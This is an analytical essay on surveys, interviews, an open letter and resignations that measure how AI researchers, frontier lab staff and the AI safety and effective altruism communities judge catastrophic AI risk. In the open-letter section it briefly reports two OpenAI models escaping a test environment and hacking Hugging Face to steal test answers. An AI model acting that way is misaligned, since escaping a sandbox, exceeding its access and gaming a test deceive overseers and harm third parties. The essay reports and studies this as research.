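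The two surveys used different samples, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could ask the same people both questions, with the open one first, to see how many of those who answer 5% or more had volunteered extinction as a worry. They could also ask the rest of that group why they didn't mention it.

O'Donovan's team draws a stronger conclusion from the open answers, which is that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and not as potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team did not define AGI, so some who agreed may have had a fairly modest system in mind. Even so, that majority is hard to reconcile with the view that the field regards AI as just another technology.

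### Belief in AGI

The UCL team tested whether the rate at which respondents named each worry differed significantly by gender, sector, belief that AGI is inevitable, optimism, or the view that public mistrust of AI comes from ignorance. Testing every combination of 51 categories and these five characteristics could produce about 13 false positives. The team ran only some of these tests, and several results have p-values of 0.00002, low enough to remain significant after a correction for all 255.

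The correlations below are estimates from the published percentages. The AGI correlations exclude people who neither agreed nor disagreed. In the sector correlations, everyone outside universities and research organisations counts as working in a firm.

| Groups compared | Worry | Share naming it | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI inevitable / not inevitable | Existential risk or alignment | 5% / 1% | 0.10 |
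| AGI inevitable / not inevitable | Hype | 2% / 10% | −0.18 |
| AGI inevitable / not inevitable | Privacy | 5% / 2% | 0.07 |
| Women / men | Bias | 8% / 4% | 0.07 |
| Firms / universities | Hype | 7% / 4% | 0.06 |
| Firms / universities | Jobs | 9% / 7% | 0.03 |
| Firms / universities | Environment | 0% / 2% | −0.07 |

Researchers who consider AGI inevitable were five times as likely as other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as a concern. But 95% of them named something else, so the correlation is only about 0.10, or 1% of the variance. Knowing that a researcher considers AGI inevitable is therefore almost useless for predicting whether they will give either answer.

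Asking for a single worry could explain only a small part of the difference. People who doubt that AGI is coming often named hype, which left fewer of them to name anything else. But if the 90% of doubters who didn't name hype had otherwise answered as the believers did, about 4.6% of them would have named existential risk or alignment, not 1%.

A more obvious explanation is that the worry rests partly on a belief that AGI will exist. Someone who thinks it never will has little reason to fear that it will escape control. A trait such as gender, by contrast, isn't part of any argument about AI. The correlation shows that researchers' opinions are consistent with one another, but it doesn't explain why some believe AGI will exist and others don't. The influence could also run the other way, if people who find the danger alarming come to think of AGI as more certain.

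Believers in AGI worried more about existential risk, but they were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Similarly, AI Impacts' respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave more weight to both extinction and extremely good outcomes. People who expect very powerful AI seem to see both more to gain and more to lose, so the same belief can lead one researcher to worry and another to want faster development. O'Donovan's team doesn't report whether any respondents held both views.

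The team also tested optimism but published no result for it. It might seem an even more natural predictor, since hopeful people might be expected to have milder fears.

### Sector and gender

Researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field found the same tendency, but AI Impacts found no gap between the sectors in the median probability of catastrophe. Working in industry may have more to do with how people judge others' alarm than with how likely they think a catastrophe is. People at firms may also hear "the risks of AI" as criticism of their products, in which case their answers reflect something closer to loyalty.

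In their written answers, industry researchers named hype more often than academics did, and probably jobs too, although the two-point gap on jobs is near the limit of what this sample can detect. They almost never named harm to the environment. The team reports no difference between sectors in how often people named existential risk. The sectors also gave similar answers on whether most people understand AI's potential risks and whether computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

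The clearest gender difference was over bias, which women named twice as often as men. Women were also more likely to agree that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. The team had expected such differences, reasoning that people from marginalised groups tend to set different research priorities. That explanation is plausible, since a biased hiring or lending system could affect many of these women personally, but the team didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

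The team reports no gender difference over existential risk. This is weak evidence that none exists, because only about 126 people named that risk, including about 23 women if women named it at the average rate. In a sample this size, a gap of less than about 1.5 percentage points would not be statistically significant, so men could be 50% more likely than women to name existential risk without producing a statistically significant difference. AI Impacts found that women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, which also doesn't suggest that women in the field are more afraid of catastrophe. Women report more concern than men about many other hazards, but if AI researchers follow this pattern, it shows up in these two surveys only for social harms.

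### Researchers who see both high risks and high benefits

Asking whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits combines two opinions in one answer. The third of UCL respondents who said that risks and benefits are roughly equal could include people who see a lot of both and people who see very little of either. Bao, Calice and Brossard measured the two opinions separately in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025). They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they contacted, and compared them with members of the public.

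They used latent profile analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden groups whose members give similar patterns of answers. The analyst first chooses a number of groups. A computer program makes initial estimates of each group's size and average answer to each question, then calculates the probability that each person belongs to each group. It uses those probabilities to improve its estimates, and repeats the process until the numbers stop changing. The analyst tries different numbers of groups and usually keeps a solution that fits the answers well without having too many groups.

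Suppose, for example, that an "ambivalent" group rates AI's risks at 8 out of 10 on average, and a "positive" group rates them at 3. Both rate the benefits at 8, the ambivalent group is twice as large, and ratings of risk within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A scientist called Mara rates the risks at 6 and the benefits at 8. Her rating of the benefits fits both groups equally well, so only the risks matter. For each group, the height of the bell curve at her answer, relative to its peak, is:

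- ambivalent: e^(−(6 − 8)²/8) = 0.61
- positive: e^(−(6 − 3)²/8) = 0.32

Doubling the ambivalent group's figure to account for its size gives 1.21. Mara's chance of belonging to that group is therefore 1.21 ÷ (1.21 + 0.32), or 79%, so the analysis would normally place her there.

Bao, Calice and Brossard found five profiles, and O'Donovan's team gives their sizes.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
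|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. There were twice as many of them as scientists who were simply positive. This fits AI Impacts' finding that many researchers who expect AI to turn out well still see a real chance of disaster. It is also evidence against the view that AI scientists are enthusiastic because they fail to see any danger.

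The profiles are limited evidence about attitudes toward catastrophe because the study concerned AI's effects on society. A scientist could be placed in the ambivalent group for worrying about unemployment without ever thinking about extinction. The analysis will also produce groups when opinions vary smoothly, much as people can be sorted into tall, medium and short even though height is continuous. The researchers chose the labels themselves. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues had earlier used a closely related method, latent class analysis, to group 2,700 US adults by their views of AI's risks and benefits.

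Bao, Calice and Brossard also tested whether a person's profile was associated with political ideology, news consumption and deference to scientific authority (roughly, a readiness to leave decisions to scientists). O'Donovan's team mentions these tests but doesn't report the results. It would be surprising if ideology accounted for much of the disagreement among AI scientists, since it explains very little of people's worry even about climate change, a much more partisan subject. It is still an obvious predictor to test, because opinions about regulating companies often divide left from right.

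### Doubts about the route to AGI

If belief in AGI goes with worry about existential risk, it matters how many researchers expect current methods to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 79% said perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality.

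The AAAI result is compatible with the UCL finding that about half of researchers consider AGI inevitable, since a researcher can think that AGI will certainly arrive and that it will take a new method. It also suggests one reason why researchers who accept the danger in principle might not worry about it most. If the necessary breakthrough hasn't happened yet, there seems to be time to deal with the problem, while fraud and misinformation are already here.

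AAAI also made its respondents choose between two priorities, and 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. They aren't necessarily all worried about catastrophe, because the safer-sounding option would appeal both to researchers who fear AGI and to those who think it is a fantasy and want money to go to useful products.

Similarly, asking experts only whether they want more regulation doesn't reveal their reasons. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and compared them with the US public. The experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation, as O'Donovan's team notes. An expert may want rules to prevent extinction, protect privacy or keep a rival company in check.

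The UCL answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, as Tech Brew points out. Researchers who thought AGI was far off in the summer of 2024 may have changed their minds since, and their worries may have changed too. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which may reflect such a change.

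## Polls, interviews and public acts of people who work at technology companies

Employees of AI companies see the technology up close, and many of them own shares whose value depends on it. Some critics suspect them of playing down the danger to protect their money, and others of exaggerating it to make the product sound powerful. The large surveys are little help here, because they compare industry as a whole with academia, and AI Impacts found the same median probability of catastrophe in both. Most of the evidence about frontier companies comes from people who chose to speak, through interviews, an open letter and resignations.

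### What each incentive predicts

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned in a letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi, 2024). Individual employees could have similar incentives. An engineer with most of their savings in company shares would lose money if strict regulation slowed the company down, and might find it unpleasant to believe that their work could kill people.

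Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. The usual version of this charge is that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which impresses investors. Safety researchers have a different reason to sound alarmed, since company leaders who are frightened may give them bigger teams and more influence. Working at an AI company may also have little effect on beliefs, and people who were already worried may join to reduce the risk.

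| Claim | Who should sound most worried | What else should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity mute concern | Staff with few shares, and people who have left | Company staff are less worried than similar outsiders |
| Talk of danger sells | Executives and publicists | People sound more alarmed in public than in private, especially before a share sale |
| Safety staff gain from alarm | Safety teams | People who train or sell models worry little |
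| Worried people join to reduce the risk | Safety teams, and staff at companies known for safety | The worry began before the job |

If people on safety teams turn out to be worried about catastrophic risk, that could be because they profit from alarm or because worried people chose the work. Only a record of their views before they were hired could show which explanation is right.

Equity is hard to use as a predictor because it could push people either way, and its effect depends on how much one person can move the share price. Suppose an engineer owns 0.001% of a company worth $2 trillion, the value that Anthropic's share sale might have given it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The engineer's stake is worth $20 million. If a frightening post raised the company's value by 0.1%, the engineer would gain $20,000. If the company fired the engineer over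 the post and kept the half of the shares that had not yet vested, the engineer would lose $10 million. A company or a founder could therefore profit from advertising through fear, but an ordinary employee acting alone has little financial reason to try it.

### The limits of polls

A good test of these claims would be a confidential survey of randomly chosen frontier company employees that recorded each person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, their job, pay and shares, and the opinions they held before they were hired. None of the evidence in the rest of this section comes from a random sample of these employees. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would walk out together once a set condition was met. One stage of the proposal is a survey, but for now the paper's case that researchers are concerned relies on earlier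 surveys of their beliefs.

Those earlier surveys include people in industry, but the published comparisons group together everyone who works for a company, so someone who builds shopping recommendations for a retailer counts the same as someone who trains models at OpenAI.

A poll of software developers or other technology workers would also be hard to interpret if it asked only whether they worry about AI, because many would be thinking of their jobs. In the UCL survey, jobs were a more common worry than existential risk. A programmer may expect to lose their job to a mediocre chatbot without believing that AI could threaten humanity, while a well-paid researcher with no fear of unemployment may still put the chance of extinction at 10%. A useful poll would ask separately about the respondent's own job and about a defined catastrophe by a given date.

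### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

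The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. Such systems might cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one and AI improves ever faster without human help. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify all the other risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

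Only six participants raised the loss of jobs or human relevance. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the same interviews, that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. Most participants were more concerned about what the automated researchers would do next than about unemployment.

Academics were more sceptical of an explosion than company researchers were. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. All seven frontier company researchers said the subject was regularly discussed at work. Academics also have incentives, and these favour scepticism. One PhD student said that an academic who brought the subject up risked being "derided for being a bit of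 a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that academics might lose funding over it.

The participants gave several explanations for the divide. A former company researcher attributed it to seeing first-hand how fast AI had improved and how sceptical arguments had turned out to be false. Others described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" leave academia for the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), company staff also work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early data on future models months ahead. All of these differences come with the same job, so comparing people by employer can't separate their effects.

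The way Field and colleagues recruited participants probably raised the level of concern in their sample. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. But even if all ten named automated research as a top risk, so did ten of the other 15. The interviewers also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

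The other 15 weren't typical researchers either. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, some of which were about self-improving or agentic AI. Nearly all had a professional interest in the subject, though some had written critiques. They also gave their views on its urgency in an interview that was almost entirely about it, whereas the UCL survey's respondents could name any worry.

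With so few people from each kind of employer, chance can also affect the results. Even if only 65% of frontier company researchers regularly discussed these scenarios at work, all seven people in a random sample would do so about one time in 20. Field developed the themes and coded the transcripts alone, with no second person to check his judgement against, and used the AI model Claude to sort participants into positions on several questions. The study is better evidence of how company researchers and academics explain their disagreement than of how many people hold each view.

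### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They said there was "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

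The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the incident alarmed people inside and outside the companies. An event like that can change minds without any change in pay or career incentives. But those incentives were also changing, because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a public share sale.

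People could sign the letter without believing that a catastrophe was likely. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi supporting the letter, praises the wording for making it easy to sign. Signatories could support preparing for a slowdown without wanting one yet, and without endorsing a particular view of the existential danger. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Soares, whose Harvard audience Kestin and Soares surveyed, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that experts put at from 2% to more than 90%.

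The signatories expressed very different views in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and expected "a thousand beautiful futures". Both signed the same three paragraphs, so we can infer little about anyone's p(doom) from the number of people who supported the policy.

The list of signatories is more informative about who was willing to speak. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, includes 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Among the signatories were the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Many signatories worked on safety, but others worked in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), recruitment or sales. Many gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", so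 it is impossible to compare the signing rate of safety teams with that of everyone else.

Rates by company are easier to estimate. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the number of signatories by the number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

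The Google figure is the least reliable, because the signatories included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the staff total is far too small to cover the whole company. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Across those two companies, the correlation between employer and signing is about 0.13, so employer accounts for less than 2% of the variance in signing. More than 90% of the staff at each company did not sign.

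Nobody knows what the people who didn't sign thought. They may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked open letters, thought this one too weak or never heard of it. Differences between companies' signing rates are therefore hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of staff at one company are worried and a third of them sign, while 66% at another are worried and one in 20 of them sign. If nobody else signs, the signing rates are 10% and 3.3%, almost the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the company with the lower rate has more than twice the share of worried staff.

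Signing was also riskier for some employees than for others. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it, so an employee there had little reason to expect trouble and may even have hoped to please management. OpenAI endorsed it too. A signature would be stronger evidence of concern from someone whose managers opposed the letter. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they expected repercussions, though people also value privacy for other reasons.

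### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the letter's signatories, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to build such AI first because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

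Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said his estimate of more than 10% was for the next decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects warnings that nine people, including Coxon, gave within 72 hours. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the concern was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he had no settled probability of extinction but thought there were several ways AI could go badly for humanity. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

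The size of the public reaction adds nothing to this evidence. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that the public was more receptive because it had turned against data centres. It also describes availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

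The colleagues' statements weren't independent of one another either. Once Hubinger, a senior employee, had agreed with Coxon and kept his job, it became safer for others to do the same. Their posts show that a number of people held these views, but the clustering of the posts in a single week doesn't mean that opinion inside the companies suddenly changed.

Departures are even harder to count than signatures. Lichtenberg lists a handful of prominent ones since 2023, starting with Hinton's from Google. The companies in Trask's table had about 26,000 staff on LinkedIn, so even 50 resignations over safety would be 0.2% of them. People also leave for money, family or a better project, and someone who quit because their colleagues were too alarmist would have less reason to announce it. Some people who leave continue the work elsewhere. Leike signed the 2026 letter as an employee of Anthropic,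 and Coxon had moved there from OpenAI. If worried people keep moving to the company they consider safest, its staff will become more worried even if nobody changes their mind.

What a person gave up by leaving also matters. Winnerman (2026) says in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* that Coxon gave up stock options, but does not give an amount. Companies commonly grant shares that vest over several years, so after four months he may have given up mostly future wealth. That could still be a large sacrifice, or a modest one if he already had money from OpenAI or expected to find another well-paid job.

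### How the incentive claims hold up

Some people with shares in an AI company openly say that AI poses serious danger, so the simple version of the claim about pay, that they won't admit this, is false. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of survival. This was easy to say because nobody had offered him the trade, but he and his colleagues were publicly criticising the industry shortly before a share sale that stood to make many of them rich. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if Marks is right, concern tends to rise with share ownership, the opposite of what the claim implies. However, his remark is one person's impression, and the senior people at Anthropic include founders who set out to build a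 safety-minded company.

Money may affect what people say even if it doesn't affect what they believe. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If this is true, surveys of public statements may find too little concern. It would also count against the marketing claim, since executives using fear as marketing should sound more frightened in public than in private.

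Some evidence supports the marketing claim. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell its shares, and many people took it for either a blunder or a calculated advertisement, according to Axios. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company that talks about catastrophe while fighting audits gives outsiders good reason to doubt its sincerity. But OpenAI's lobbyists aren't the researchers who say they are frightened, and those researchers may be sincere even if the company is not.

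Anthropic also didn't treat Coxon's warning as good publicity. Its spokesperson responded by emphasising the strength of its safeguards, according to TNW's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* reported that the companies were "in full panic" about public opinion and feared that both US political parties would rush to slow or stop AI. This doesn't prove that nobody intended a marketing campaign, because such campaigns can backfire. But it is hard to see what Coxon would have been selling after he resigned, or why a company would want its own head of alignment science to announce that it had no plan.

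Many of Coxon's supporters do work on safety, as the claim about safety staff predicts, but Coxon himself and some of the letter's signatories trained models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and a chief scientist does not need to raise alarm about AI to get a budget. Career interest could still make safety researchers more worried than they would otherwise be, and there are no figures on how worried the other teams are.

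The idea that worried people join AI companies to reduce the risk fits more of the evidence than the other explanations do, partly because it makes the fewest predictions. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind said he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June 2026, said his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, had the highest rate of signatures. That rate could also reflect its chief executive's example, or what people learn and hear once they work there.

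This explanation also accounts for people who fear AI but continue to build it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders who think a slowdown may become necessary but believe that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. An employee may similarly reason that if they leave, someone less careful will replace them. Although this argument is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a large salary, it makes staying in the job weak evidence that an employee is unconcerned.

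People's stated reasons for joining an AI company are less reliable evidence than what they wrote before they had anything to gain. For example, Chivers (2026) points out in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who backed Coxon's warning when he joined OpenAI's board, had published an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. Amodei co-founded Anthropic years later, so neither man can have first taken an interest in the subject to promote the company. The same can't be assumed of the thousands of people the frontier companies have hired since.

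## Surveys inside the AI safety and effective altruism communities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and many prominent AI safety researchers say his writings drew them into the field. A few overlapping communities have formed around the catastrophic risk from AI that he described. Their members estimate this risk to be much higher than AI researchers at large did when AI Impacts surveyed them. Members may have been worried before they joined, or membership may have made them worried.

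### The communities and what connects them

"AI safety research" usually refers to work on alignment and on keeping control of very capable systems, while people who study bias and other present harms tend to call their subject AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that defining AI safety research as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is at odds with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

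Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The movement first focused on causes such as malaria nets and later made AI a priority. Rationalists, who share an interest in reasoning well, gather on the web forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers also post their work. Accelerationists oppose these groups' calls for caution and want AI developed faster.

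Funding and hiring link the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with strong ties to effective altruism, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Donors close to the movement also fund two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has hired people from the frontier companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the movement. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism comes from inside the same network.

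### How worried the members are

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts.

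The two questions differ, however. The Summit's organisers didn't mention AI, so their figure covers every cause of catastrophe. One respondent attributed most of their estimate to the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself.

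The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median attendee gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which explains about 6% of the variance. With a sample of 59, it was just short of statistical significance.

Giving a risk a high probability also didn't determine whether attendees wanted more spent on it. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on reducing the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on reducing the risk that people use AI to seize power. Some may have thought that work on misaligned AI was already well funded.

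Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed a similar population in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) replied. He asked how likely it was that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%. He also asked how likely the same loss was to result from a lack of technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%.

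The phrase "drastically less" valuable can cover futures in which nobody dies. One respondent who answered 50% said their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran another survey of people in the field that year. Their question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse, so it should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's. But the median estimate among their 75 respondents was 10%. Bensinger pointed out that their list of answers had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low numbers seem normal. His own respondents knew he worked at MIRI and was worried himself, which may have pushed their answers up.

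| Survey | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

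All three community surveys found higher estimates of catastrophic risk than AI Impacts' did, so the gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the question asked and on who replied.

Members of these communities also disagree with each other. In Bensinger's survey, the median estimate was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. These figures are rough because only five respondents said they worked at MIRI and 17 named no employer. Removing the MIRI staff would lower the overall mean only from 40% to about 35%.

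Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a catastrophe caused by unsolved safety problems above 10%. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so.

### Concern and involvement in effective altruism

The best data on how involvement in the community relates to views on AI come from the EA Survey, a repeated survey of effective altruists. It measures how highly respondents prioritise AI risks, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. In the 2024 round, 35% of respondents called AI risks a top priority. Highly engaged members gave more weight to AI than others did, and less to climate change and global poverty. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities calls engagement "by far the strongest predictor" of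 what members prioritise.

Engagement is the strongest predictor in this list, but it is still not very strong. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged members gave their top rating only to causes that affect the long-term future, such as AI and pandemics, compared with 26% of less engaged members. That is a correlation of about 0.22, which explains 5% of the variance. The measure of engagement is also slightly circular, because working at an effective altruist organisation is an example of its highest level, and such jobs are easier to find for people who want to work on AI than for those who want to work on global health.

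Members' opinions predicted their priorities much better. Those who thought that the long-term future matters most, or who were comfortable supporting projects that would probably fail but do a lot of good if they succeeded, tended to favour long-term causes. An average of four such opinions had a correlation of 0.55 with that preference, which means it explained 30% of the variance. This is far stronger than any link with gender, employer or age in the surveys of AI researchers. But these opinions, like belief in AGI, are premises of the argument for prioritising such causes, so the correlation mostly shows that members' views are consistent.

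In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, effective altruists who read LessWrong had 2.5 times the odds of making AI their top priority as other respondents with similar characteristics. For example, if 20% of the others put AI first, 38% of the LessWrong readers would. Rethink Charity warned against making too much of this, since its statistical models of how respondents rated each cause explained only 2 to 11% of the variance.

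*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disputes the view that committed members put AI first. It presents a 2024 survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an effective altruist cause. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. About 35% disagreed that the movement's shift towards long-term causes was positive, and 30% agreed. They expected one another to be keener on the shift than they were, so, like Bensinger, they overestimated agreement within their community.

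Rethink Priorities replied that AI and biosecurity ranked highest among the more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations in its own data. The two teams asked different questions, one about how promising each cause was and the other about how much of the movement's resources it should get. The smaller survey also drew people from more than ten cause areas, so its sample may contain a smaller share of AI specialists than the movement does. Rethink Priorities' figures are the better guide to the movement's priorities, but in both surveys a large minority thought the movement had gone too far towards AI.

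### Joining, persuasion, study and leaving

The gap between these communities and other AI researchers could arise without anyone changing their mind. A small field could recruit entirely from people like the 9% of AI Impacts' 2022 respondents who put at least a 50% chance on extremely bad outcomes. The Summit's organisers also chose whom to invite. A critic complained that they had favoured people who shared a set of ideas, recommended that those people read memos promoting the same ideas, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that a meeting on existential risk draws people who are more concerned about it, but thought the memos had less influence because many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

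Comparing people's views before and after they joined would show how much of the gap is due to recruitment. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time?*, came close by matching the responses of 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Over those two years, 36 of them (19.6%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven (3.8%) lowered it from that level. If moves in each direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 100,000 tries. AI became the single top cause for 24 people and stopped being the top cause for 13, a difference that could be chance.

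So some members did change their minds after joining. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, 42% of respondents also said they had changed cause since joining, most often away from global poverty. Of those who chose the long-term future as their top cause, 55% had started with a different priority. These answers rely on memory, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists who worry about AI were already worried when they joined.

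Recruitment could still explain the views of AI safety researchers, even if effective altruism changes some members' minds about AI. A student might join the effective altruism community to fight malaria, become worried about AI there, and then apply for a job in AI safety. The safety organisation would be hiring someone who was already worried.

It is harder to tell whether friends or arguments persuade members, because members encounter both at once. AI was also in the news between 2015 and 2017, and Hurford and Barnett had no matched group of outsiders, whose views might have shifted as much. Among AI Impacts' researchers, the median was only four points higher for those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines than for those who had thought little. If thinking about the subject explained the whole gap between researchers and members, the researchers who had thought a lot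 should have been closer to the Summit's 25%, unless members study different or better material. Study also can't easily explain why MIRI's staff were so much more worried than OpenAI's, since everyone Bensinger surveyed worked on the subject.

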